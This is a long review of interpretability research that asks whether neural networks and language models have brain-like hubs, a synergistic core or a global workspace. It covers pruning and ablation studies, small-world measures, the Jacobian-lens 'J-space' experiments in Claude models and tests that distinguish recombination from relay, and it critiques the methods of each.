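*Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (You, Leskovec and colleagues, 2020) imposed 3,942 wiring patterns on a network that classifies small images and measured how well it learned with each. The team divided the units of every layer among 64 nodes. A unit could send signals only to units in the next layer that belonged to its own node or a linked node. The team adjusted the network's width to keep the amount of computation almost constant across patterns.

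The wiring patterns with the lowest error had moderate clustering and short paths. The fully connected network had an error rate of 33.34%, compared with 32.05% for the best pattern and 32.77% for one copied from the macaque cortex. When the team trained a fully connected network and kept only its strongest weights, the remaining pattern was closer to the best-performing patterns but did not match them. However, the patterns came from a generator that gives nodes almost equal numbers of links and then rewires links at random, so few of them would have had pronounced hubs. The results show that sparse wiring can help slightly, but they provide little evidence about a connective core.

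Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for modules in the weights that networks learn. Each neuron was a node, and the absolute value of a weight was the strength of a link. They divided each network into 12 clusters and calculated

n-cut = sum over clusters of (link weight that leaves the cluster) / (total link weight of its nodes)

A low n-cut means the clusters are well separated. In the earlier twelve-node network, each group has 14 link ends, two of which lead outside the group, so the n-cut is 3 × 2/14 = 0.43. The version without hubs has the same n-cut, so this measure cannot detect hubs.

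Filan and colleagues compared each trained network with copies whose weights they had shuffled within layers. All the large image classifiers they tested were more clusterable than at least 99 of 100 shuffled copies. Smaller networks gave mixed results that depended on the training method. Some networks had to add the digits in two side-by-side images, which lets separate groups of neurons process each image. Relative to their shuffled copies, these networks were more clusterable than networks that always saw two images of the same digit.

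A forerunner, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), found that all its networks trained on pictures of clothing were more modular than 320 shuffled copies, but only one in ten of those trained on the small photographs were. It still describes the trained networks as rather monolithic. A network's modules are unlikely to be due to chance if it is more modular than its shuffled copies, but they can still be weak.

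### Adding a cost for long connections

The networks in these studies have no physical layout, so their training doesn't penalize long connections more than short ones. In 2023 Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues added such a penalty to recurrent networks, whose connections form loops. They gave the units positions in space and trained the networks to solve a task while limiting their wiring. The networks became modular and small-world, and units with similar functions ended up near one another. Achterberg argues, in the University of Cambridge's account, that the need to solve problems and the need to save resources together help explain why brains look as they do.

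This supports the view that brain-like wiring can arise without selection for a workspace. It does not show that a wiring cost produces a connective core, since a modular small-world network may have no pronounced hubs.

Later work has extended the approach. *Brain-inspired wiring economics for artificial neural networks* applies a wiring cost to four kinds of recurrent network, each with 131 units and fewer than 10% of the possible links. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* uses the actual positions of brain regions. Its networks learned a cognitive task, and only those with a spatial layout could predict real fMRI activity. Geometry influenced the networks first, and its influence partly faded as they learned the task. Wiring that resembled a connectome became stable before the networks could predict brain activity. Distance therefore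 seems to provide an initial pattern that learning modifies.

Standard transformers have no comparable constraint on long connections. A head in the first layer can pass information to a head in the last layer through the residual stream, without needing a longer connection than it would to reach a nearby layer. If brains have hubs mainly because long axons take more material and energy, there is little reason to expect hubs among attention heads.

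### Hub neurons in language models

Zheng, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, found hub-like nodes. The nodes in their network are the individual numbers in the residual stream at one layer, which they call neurons. Two neurons are strongly linked if their values rise and fall together as the model processes a text.

The team averaged these networks over many texts for two small Qwen2.5 models and picked the 50 neurons with the highest degree as hubs. Nearly 40 of them were also hubs for every individual text. In five Qwen2.5 models, the team then disabled 1% of the neurons in a middle layer by setting them to zero and gave the models a multiple-choice exam. Disabling random neurons lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and disabling the most active neurons lowered it by at least 20%. Disabling the hubs lowered it the most, from 45% in the smallest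 model to 70% in the largest.

These hubs resemble a connective core because the same set matters for every text, but they are parts of the shared channel, not processes that use it. The links show only that their values vary together. A neuron may also have many links because it belongs to one large correlated group, a weakness of searching by degree that Power and colleagues identified in brain studies. Zheng and colleagues did not test for modules, so they cannot tell connector hubs from provincial ones.

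The exam results show that the models depend on these neurons, but setting a neuron to zero can do more than remove the information it carries. If its value is normally far from zero, later layers receive input unlike any in training. Replacing each hub's value with its average would be a less disruptive test.

### Small-world structure among attention heads

In Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, the nodes are attention heads. The team gave each model 400 reasoning questions and recorded the queries each head computed while the model answered. It then measured how similarly each pair of heads varied from question to question, and kept the most similar 25% of pairs as links. Their version of the small-world index uses efficiency instead of path length, with null networks that have the same degrees:

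index = (clustering / null clustering) × (efficiency / null efficiency)

Across six models, the index increased with how well the model predicted the correct answers. On the easier questions, it was 0.92 in Llama 3.2 1B and 1.82 in Qwen3 14B. The models also differ in size, which could account for both trends, but a similar change occurred within a single model as it trained. In Pythia-6.9B, the index rose from 0.68 to 1.01 on the easier questions and from 0.46 to 1.19 on the harder ones.

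An index of 1 means the network is no more small-world than its null networks. By this measure, Pythia therefore had essentially no small-world structure on the easier questions at the end of training. The null networks were also made by swapping links, which ignores the constraints on correlations.

The similarity measure can also give higher scores to heads whose activity has more dimensions, because it finds pairs of directions in which two heads vary together and adds up the transformed correlations. Some of these correlations may be accidental. If each of two heads had 100 dimensions of pure noise, the best-matched directions would still have correlations of up to about 0.87 over 400 questions. Heads with high-dimensional activity could therefore look like hubs without having any particular relation to the others.

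Huang and colleagues also estimated each head's importance, meaning how much a small change in the strength of its output would affect the model's predictions. They then calculated each head's "bridge score", a weighted participation coefficient. In Llama 3.2 3B, 89% of the heads in the top quarter by importance had a bridge score at or below the median, compared with 37% of the rest. The important heads were also more likely to have most of their link weight inside their own module.

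If the model relied on a connective core, its important heads should have high bridge scores. This result suggests that it does not rely on one. However, the formula gives a head with no links the highest possible bridge score, so some of the heads that count as bridges may be isolated.

The team then tested the scores by pruning, which removes weights to make a model smaller. They protected layers and heads with low bridge scores and high shares of links inside their modules. With 70% of its weights removed, Qwen3 8B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 20.1 with this method and 30.1 with uniform pruning. But when the team used only the scores of individual heads and treated all layers alike, perplexity was 40.1, worse than with uniform pruning. The benefit therefore came from combining layer and head scores, so the test gives little independent support to the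 claim about individual heads.

Other studies define the nodes differently. *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment* (2025) treats each of 62,480 attention heads as a separate network. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) groups model components into communities and finds a broad range of participation coefficients. This range does not establish that the components with high participation also have many links. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) measures global efficiency and modularity in networks of interacting heads. In the earlier twelve-node example, these two measures had the same values with and without hubs.

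### A synergistic core in the middle layers

The closest link between this work and Shanahan's hypothesis is a study he co-wrote, *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026). It applied the method Luppi and colleagues had used to separate synergy from redundancy in brain recordings to language models.

They studied models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The nodes were attention heads, except in the DeepSeek model, where they were experts. The analysis had four steps:

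1. Each model answered prompts from six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a dialogue in which one character comforts another. Each answer was 100 tokens long.
2. For every token of the answer, the team recorded the length of each head's output vector. This gave one number per head per token.
3. For every pair of heads, they calculated how much synergy and redundancy persisted from one token to the next, and averaged the results over the prompts.
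4. As in the brain study, they ranked every head by its average synergy with all the others, and again by redundancy. A head's score is the first rank minus the second, and the heads with high scores make up the synergistic core.

In every model, the middle layers had the highest scores, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. Luppi and colleagues had found a similar arrangement in the brain, with redundancy strongest in sensory and motor regions and synergy strongest in the association areas between them.

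The pattern is a product of training. It was absent from the earliest saved copies of Pythia-1B and emerged gradually during training. The order of the layers alone cannot produce it, because that order never changed.

The team then built two networks for each model, one with links weighted by synergy and one with links weighted by redundancy. The synergy network had higher global efficiency in every model, and the redundancy network had higher modularity. Human brain recordings show the same contrast.

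### Disabling and training the core

To find out whether the core matters, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues disabled heads or experts one after another, either starting with the most synergistic or in random order. At each token they compared the predictions of the damaged model with those of the intact one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = sum over possible next tokens of p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability the intact model gives a token and q is the probability the damaged model gives it. If the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the damaged model gives both 0.5, D is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Both models always received the text that the intact model had written, so early errors could not build up.

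Disabling components in order from most to least synergistic changed the predictions more than disabling them in random order. Because a changed prediction is not necessarily a worse one, the team also measured accuracy on mathematics problems. They added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic quarter of heads, the most redundant quarter or a random quarter. Accuracy fell most with noise in the synergistic heads and least with noise in the redundant ones.

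Comparing synergistic heads with randomly chosen ones confounds synergy with layer position. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so disabling them damages a few layers heavily, while disabling random heads spreads the damage over the whole model. A stricter control would disable the same number of less synergistic heads in the same layers. If this did as much damage, the result would show that middle layers matter, which would be much less surprising.

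In the fine-tuning experiment, which has a similar limitation, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B further on mathematics while updating only half its attention heads: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half. The choice of heads made no significant difference when the model learned by imitating worked solutions. But updating the synergistic half gave the best results when the model learned by reinforcement, which rewards correct answers to problems it tries itself.

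The advantage was 1.4 standard deviations over the random half and 5.0 over the redundant half. These figures measure the difference in accuracy relative to the variation between runs, so a large figure means the advantage was consistent, but not necessarily large in percentage points. The team tested only one model, with only five runs per condition. The team suggests that imitation encourages memorisation, which can happen anywhere in a model, whereas reinforcement encourages general solutions that depend on the core. That would fit Shanahan's claim that a core matters most for new combinations, but the experiment did not compare practised problems with unfamiliar ones.

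### Is the synergistic core a connective core?

The length of a head's output is a very coarse signal. The vectors (3, 4), (5, 0) and (−5, 0) all have a length of 5, but a later head could respond quite differently to each. If the content of a head's output changed but its length stayed the same, the recording would show no change. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also measured the length before applying the weights that write a head's output into the stream, so a head with a long output might add little to it. They acknowledge that length is a simplification and that they left out the feed-forward parts.

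As in the brain study, the measure of synergy can be positive for two heads that do not interact. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, add that the results cover only pairs of heads, so they miss information that appears only when three or more are considered together. They also say that the study used the common method of calculating redundancy, which they warn suits normally distributed signals and may not suit others. A vector's length can't be negative, so its distribution is at best approximately normal.

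The ranking causes a different difficulty, because the core does not have to contain the heads with the most synergy. Suppose a model has 12 heads, with rank 12 the highest:

| Head | Synergy rank | Redundancy rank | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| C | 8 | 11 | −3 |

Head A has the most synergy, but head B scores higher even though its synergy is below average. The differences between the two rankings add up to zero across all 12 heads, so some heads will look synergistic unless the rankings are identical. The evidence for a real pattern is therefore its regular shape across the layers and its absence before training, not the existence of a top-ranked group.

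The study did not look for the features of a connective core, such as connector hubs or a rich club, and it compared the two networks with each other instead of with null networks. In a weighted network, doubling the strength of every link doubles the global efficiency, however the links are arranged. Higher efficiency in the synergy network could therefore come from stronger or more evenly spread links, without any hubs.

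The resemblance to the brain may also have a simpler cause. Near the input, many heads process the same token, and near the output, many contribute to the same prediction. This would create redundancy at both ends of a trained model and leave the middle more synergistic by comparison. Brains also have inputs and outputs, so they could share this pattern with language models even if neither had a workspace.

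The low bridge scores that Huang and colleagues found do not settle the question either, because their network links heads with similar activity. Two heads that supply complementary information may have no link, like the two coins in the exclusive-or example. A head could therefore combine information from many others and still look isolated.

A closer test would measure influence directly by changing the output of one head, recording how every later head responds, and using the size of each response as the strength of a link. Researchers could then look for heads that carry influence between different modules, and compare these heads with those in null networks that keep the layers and the total influence of each head.

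Even this test could miss a workspace that lies in the stream itself. If many later heads read the same few directions of the stream, and these directions can hold only one content at a time, the model would have a shared channel with limited capacity even though no head was a hub. To find such a channel, researchers have to identify the directions and change what they carry.

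## Interventions on workspace-like structures in language models

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) searched the residual stream of the company's Claude models for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later in the text. They chose this criterion because people can usually put into words what they are conscious of. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

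### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a system changes when each input changes slightly. For every layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J = average of (change in the final stream / small change in the stream at this layer)

The average covers 1,000 texts and includes effects on the current token and on later ones. The model's fixed matrix W turns the final stream into a score for each vocabulary token. The product WJ therefore contains one direction per token, which the team calls a lens vector. The further the stream points along the lens vector for "spider", the more likely the model is, on average, to output "spider" at some point.

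Averaging across texts separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that occurs in only one context. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "spider" by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 in three texts. A push in another direction raises it by 0.9 in the first text but lowers it by 0.5 and 0.4 in the others. The averages are 0.7 and 0, so the lens vector points partly along the first direction and not at all along the second.

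The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so a sum of enough lens vectors could reproduce any state of the stream. The team therefore defines the J-space as only those states that are sums of a few lens vectors, normally at most 25, with positive weights.

### Swapping one concept for another

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model first has to identify the animal. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its lens vector was active in the middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of the spider and ant vectors and left the rest of the residual stream alone, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Over 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category, the swap produced the answer that fit the replacement 70% of the time.

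Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swaps of the answer, so the model used the concept before it had worked out the answer. This counts against the explanation that the ant vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "6".

The team also tested whether swapping information outside the J-space changes the model's answers equally well. They estimated the model's full representation of each intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part typically made up 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it produced the answer matching the new concept in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder produced the matching answer in 28% of questions, which fell to 6% when the team kept the J-space part from changing.

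Broadcast also requires many processes to be able to use the same content. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives general readers an example in which a single swap of France for China changed the answers to four questions, about the capital, language, continent and currency. The full experiment used 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, it succeeded in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none with numbers. Failures were most common where the original concept was barely present in the J-space. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens vectors for number words may not match the directions it uses.

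### Routine and flexible tasks

When the model read a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence in the middle of the text. The word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space about equally often in all these tasks, but it affected only some of them.

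This resembles Shanahan's claim that practised skills do not need the core. In a much larger intervention, the team removed the ten strongest lens vectors at every token, and the result also resembled his claim. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, but the model could still answer multiple-choice questions and judge whether a text was positive or negative. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because the text then held the intermediate results.

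The parallel depends on evidence that the surviving tasks are routine for the model. The team cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and suggests that automatic processing in language models could be defined as processing that does not need it. Under that definition, no automatic task could ever be found to need the J-space. A better test would measure practice separately, for example by how often similar tasks occurred in training.

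### Ignition in the middle layers

The team numbers the layers from 0 at the input to 100 at the output. Before about layer 38, the J-space contains little that a person can interpret. Between layers 38 and 92 it contains abstract concepts, which often persist from one token to the next. In the last few layers it mostly contains the next word. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also found their synergistic core in the middle layers.

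Gurnee and colleagues tested for ignition by replacing a country's name in a sentence with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In the early layers, the state of the stream reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, it was usually close to the state for one country or the other, and near a threshold, a small change in the blend switched it from one to the other. Few sentences produced a state halfway between the two, even with the most ambiguous blends.

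Dehaene and Naccache had asked for a test of this kind in the first draft of their commentary. They accept that the J-space makes an all-or-none transition, but still list ignition among the properties that nobody has fully demonstrated in the model. In their theory, whether a content enters the workspace should also depend on whether other contents already occupy it.

A sharp transition doesn't require feedback either. Suppose every layer replaces a proportion x with 3x² − 2x³. Over four layers, a proportion of 0.60 rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80 and then 0.90, while 0.40 falls to 0.10. A series of one-way steps can therefore be as sudden as ignition without self-sustaining activity. The transition also occurred in the rest of the stream, outside the J-space, slightly later and less sharply.

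### How much the J-space holds

At a typical token in the middle band, about 25 lens vectors are active, and together they explain less than 10% of the stream's variance. Dehaene and Naccache note that 25 is far more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, but several vectors can represent parts of one idea.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this with lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the J-space held only about six of the words already read at any time across all the layers of the band, and one or two in a single layer. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared in the J-space after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read. The J-space was evidently representing the category rather than storing 80 separate words. When the list switched from one category to another, the old words disappeared within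 a few items.

This displacement, which looks like competition for limited space, may instead occur because old words are no longer useful, even if there is room for them. Attention can retrieve an earlier word from the place where it occurred, so there is little need to keep the word active at later tokens.

In a more direct test, the model had to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and a calculation. When one of two concepts was present at a token, the other was present 46% of the time, close to the 53% expected if they did not affect each other. For a concept and a calculation, the figure was 9%, compared with an expected 29%. The result of the calculation was still present somewhere in the sentence in 72% of trials, down from 95% when the calculation was the only task. The concept and the calculation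 mostly alternated, which is one of the ways Shanahan suggests coalitions might share the core.

### What kind of hub is the J-space?

Gurnee and colleagues call the J-space a "broadcast hub". They measured broadcast both from one layer to the next at the same token and from one token to later ones.

For the first, they compared how strongly the next feed-forward part responds to lens vectors and to random directions:

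gain = size of the response to a lens vector / typical size of the response to a random direction

The gain was about 1 before the middle band, rose to about 10 within it and fell again in the final layers. The gain for the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1 throughout. The team also matched each neuron's weights to the best-fitting direction from a set with equal numbers of lens vectors and neuron directions. The share of neurons whose best match was a lens vector rose from about 15% before the band to 60–65% within it.

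The team measured broadcast between tokens by scoring every attention head on how strongly it copied lens vectors and on whether each copy resembled its original more than it resembled the other vectors. They called the top 1% of heads in the middle band "broadcast heads" and disabled them. For comparison, they disabled equal numbers of random heads in the same layers.

| Measure | Broadcast heads disabled | Random heads disabled |
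|---|---|---|
| Leading J-space words that remained, in the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Next-word predictions that changed | 5% | 2% |
| Reports of an injected concept (54% with all heads working) | 9% | No fall |

For the last row, the team added a concept's lens vector to the residual stream while the model read a question, and asked the model what thought it detected. The broadcast heads mattered for this task but had little effect on ordinary text.

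The hubs in brain maps are regions, whereas the J-space is a set of directions in the model's residual stream. Suppose two units have activities of 3 and 1. A neuron that adds them receives 4, and one that subtracts the second from the first receives 2. The sum and the difference can carry separate messages, although both messages use both units. Disabling either unit would damage both messages, so neither message has a single unit as its hub.

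Dehaene and Naccache consider the overlapping codes in language models an important difference from the workspace they propose, which consists of dedicated neurons. They think physical constraints favoured dedicated neurons in brains, though they cite recordings from prefrontal cortex that suggest overlapping codes there too.

If the nodes of a network map were directions instead of heads or units, lens vectors would probably have a high degree, because so many neurons read from them. It would still be unclear whether they were connector hubs or provincial hubs, because the team did not show that the rest of the model consists of distinct modules.

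Part of the broad influence may also come from how the lens selects its vectors. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that a method based on effects on future words should be expected to find directions with large internal effects. The objection is reasonable, but the method selects vectors the same way in the early layers, where their gain is only about 1. A stricter comparison would use other directions with equally large average effects on the final stream, chosen without reference to words.

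In the same set of commentaries, which Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model whose weights are public.

### Attention as routing over fixed wiring

A trained model's weights stay the same from text to text, but attention changes which tokens exchange information. Suppose two earlier tokens have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the current token produces the query (2, 0). The query's match with each key is the sum of the products of their numbers, which gives scores of 2 and 0. Attention converts these scores into shares:

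share of a token = e^score / (sum of e^score over all the tokens)

The head takes 88% of its input from the first token and 12% from the second. If a different current token produced the query (0, 2), the shares would reverse without any change to the model's weights.

This is content-dependent routing, as in Baars and colleagues' account. But a transformer also has fixed features that serve many contents. A layer's lens vectors are the same for every text, and the same few broadcast heads relay many different concepts. In this respect the model resembles the router that Zylberberg and colleagues describe.

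Lens vectors matched the weights that attention heads use to copy information much better than the weights that determine which positions the heads attend to. Attention therefore seems mainly to carry J-space contents, and only to a lesser extent to be directed by them.

### Networks with a built-in workspace

Researchers have also designed networks with a workspace built in. In 2022 Anirudh Goyal and colleagues described one in which specialised modules compete to write to a few shared memory slots, and all the modules then receive the contents. Such networks can coordinate their modules better or transfer what they learn to new tasks. But *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) objects that researchers have judged these networks by performance and by what happens when the workspace is disabled. These tests show whether a workspace helps but not what the modules do with its contents.

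He and Wu illustrate the problem with the example of a network that has to output the location of a football. One module has information about who holds each object, and another has information about where each person is. The first module might send the name of the person with the football, and the second could then look up that person's location, which He and Wu call recombination. Or the first module might somehow have computed the location already, and the second only passes it on, which they call relay. The network gives the right answer in both cases and fails in both if the channel is cut.

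To tell the two apart, they use a second input to the network:

- In the original input, Jeff has the football. He is in the room, and Bill is in the hospital.
- In the second input, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen.

They run the network on the original input but replace the first module's message with the one it produced for the second input. The answer then depends on what the second module does:

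| What the second module does | Answer |
|---|---|
| Ignores the message | Room |
| Relays a location it receives | Kitchen |
| Looks up Bill in its own records | Hospital |

The different locations for Bill are essential. If he were in the kitchen in both inputs, relay and recombination would give the same answer.

### Recombination, relay and an unused broadcast

He and Wu built a small language model (6.9 million parameters) whose modules could communicate only through a workspace. They trained four versions, which correctly answered 98% of questions that required both modules' records. Turning off the workspace reduced accuracy on these questions by 69 to 78 percentage points, but by at most 2.3 points on questions that one module could answer alone.

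When He and Wu replaced the message, the models gave the recombined answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% when the message was left alone. The replacement worked by changing which record the second module retrieved. When He and Wu kept the replaced message but restored that module's original memory queries, the original output returned in all but one case. In another version of the network, three modules with different records shared a single message, and all three gave their own recombined answers in 84% of trials.

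The architecture did not guarantee this result. He and Wu trained two networks with the same design on different data. Both depended on the workspace and answered nearly every question correctly, but one relayed in 511 of 512 cases while the other recombined in all 512. The usual tests gave the same result for both networks.

In another design, one module could read all the records. Two networks of this kind answered every test question correctly, but their workspace contributed almost nothing to the answers, even though its competition and broadcast worked. Setting everything the modules received from the broadcast to zero left 2,017 of 2,048 answers correct, and replacing the broadcast with one from another input changed none of the 2,048 outputs. The replacement test shows more clearly that the broadcast's content made no difference, because the few errors after zeroing may have occurred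 because an all-zero broadcast was unlike anything in training.

Disabling a workspace can also fail to reveal that a network uses it. He and Wu added a second route between the modules in two networks and trained them to work with or without the workspace. Turning the workspace off reduced the number of correct answers out of 512 by only 22 in the first network and 6 in the second. But replacing a message changed 76 outputs in the first network and 134 in the second to the recombined answer, while random changes of the same size did this only 3 and 2 times. For the same reason, a patient who copes well after damage to a hub might have been using that hub before the injury.

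A hub's position in a network does not show that the network uses it, and even a deficit after the hub is removed leaves open how it is used. The swaps in Claude provide some of the missing evidence. When China replaces France in the J-space and the answer becomes Beijing, the model has combined the new concept with a question the swap left unchanged, which resembles recombination. The Spanish passage, however, shows that a concept can be in the J-space without affecting the task.

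He and Wu suggest applying their test to workspace-like representations in large models. They have already tried it on Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary transformer, at one known step in which the model generates a name and later looks it up in a table. Replacing the name's representation raised the number of recombined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128, a weaker effect than in their own networks.

### Does a transformer have a connective core?

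The experiments can be compared with the three roles Shanahan gives the core and with the metastable dynamics his theory requires. The evidence on each supports opposing interpretations.

| Property | Reading in favour | Reading against |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | One swap changes answers to several kinds of question | There may be no modules for a broadcast to reach |
| Coupling | Later layers combine concepts with the question | Earlier layers affect later ones, but not the reverse |
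| Competition | A calculation tends to exclude other concepts | Two concepts can be present together |
| Metastability | Contents persist and then change quickly | In the list experiments, new input caused the changes |

The case for broadcast is the strongest. However, while Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a set of representations that the model can report and use flexibly, they are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream, in which the contents influence one another and enter through shared mechanisms. A global workspace in the traditional sense would also have to connect specialised modules. If arithmetic and story-writing used separate mechanisms that both happened to affect future words, the lens could pick out both even without a single shared workspace.

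Coupling is more of a problem, because Shanahan defines it as continuous influence in both directions. While a transformer processes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A late layer can affect an early one only through the token the model writes, which becomes the next input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token can carry at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits, far less than the residual stream can carry. Gurnee and colleagues reply that a series of layers can perform the same steps as a recurrent network, but only as many steps as there are layers. This could produce the same result as an exchange between two processes, even though the layers do not influence each other in both directions.

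The results for two simultaneous tasks suggest that the J-space has some limits but no general rule of one winner at a time. He and Wu also found that modules could recombine broadcast information when all their messages had fixed, equal weights, so a network can make good use of a broadcast without competition for access to it. This counts against treating broadcast and competition as necessary parts of a single process, although a brain might still need both.

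How much these differences matter depends on the question. Dehaene and Naccache consider implementation details largely irrelevant to whether a machine can process information consciously, and they call the discovery of the J-space a landmark. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, which Shanahan co-wrote, shows how strongly such judgements depend on the level at which a system is described. In its illustrative model, the credence that current language models are capable of consciousness ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8 under different assumptions. But the connective core hypothesis concerns physical structure as well as function, so a workspace in Baars's sense would not be enough to confirm it.

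Metastability has the weakest support. A brain stays active without a task, but a language model is inactive between inputs. Dehaene and Naccache point out that a transformer therefore cannot reproduce the spontaneous patterns that sleep and anaesthesia disrupt. Attention may do some of what sustained activity does in a brain. In a preliminary experiment they describe, the first word of a sequence determined the last, and the number of words in between varied. Removing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent.

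A model can keep writing without new input from a user because each word it produces becomes input for the next step. Researchers could record the J-space during this process and measure how long each content lasts. Having the model always pick the most likely word would remove the noise of random selection, which might otherwise cause the changes. Shanahan's oscillator network also had no noise. Contents that lasted for a while and then gave way to others, without repeating in a loop, would be much better evidence of metastability than changes that follow a new word in a list.
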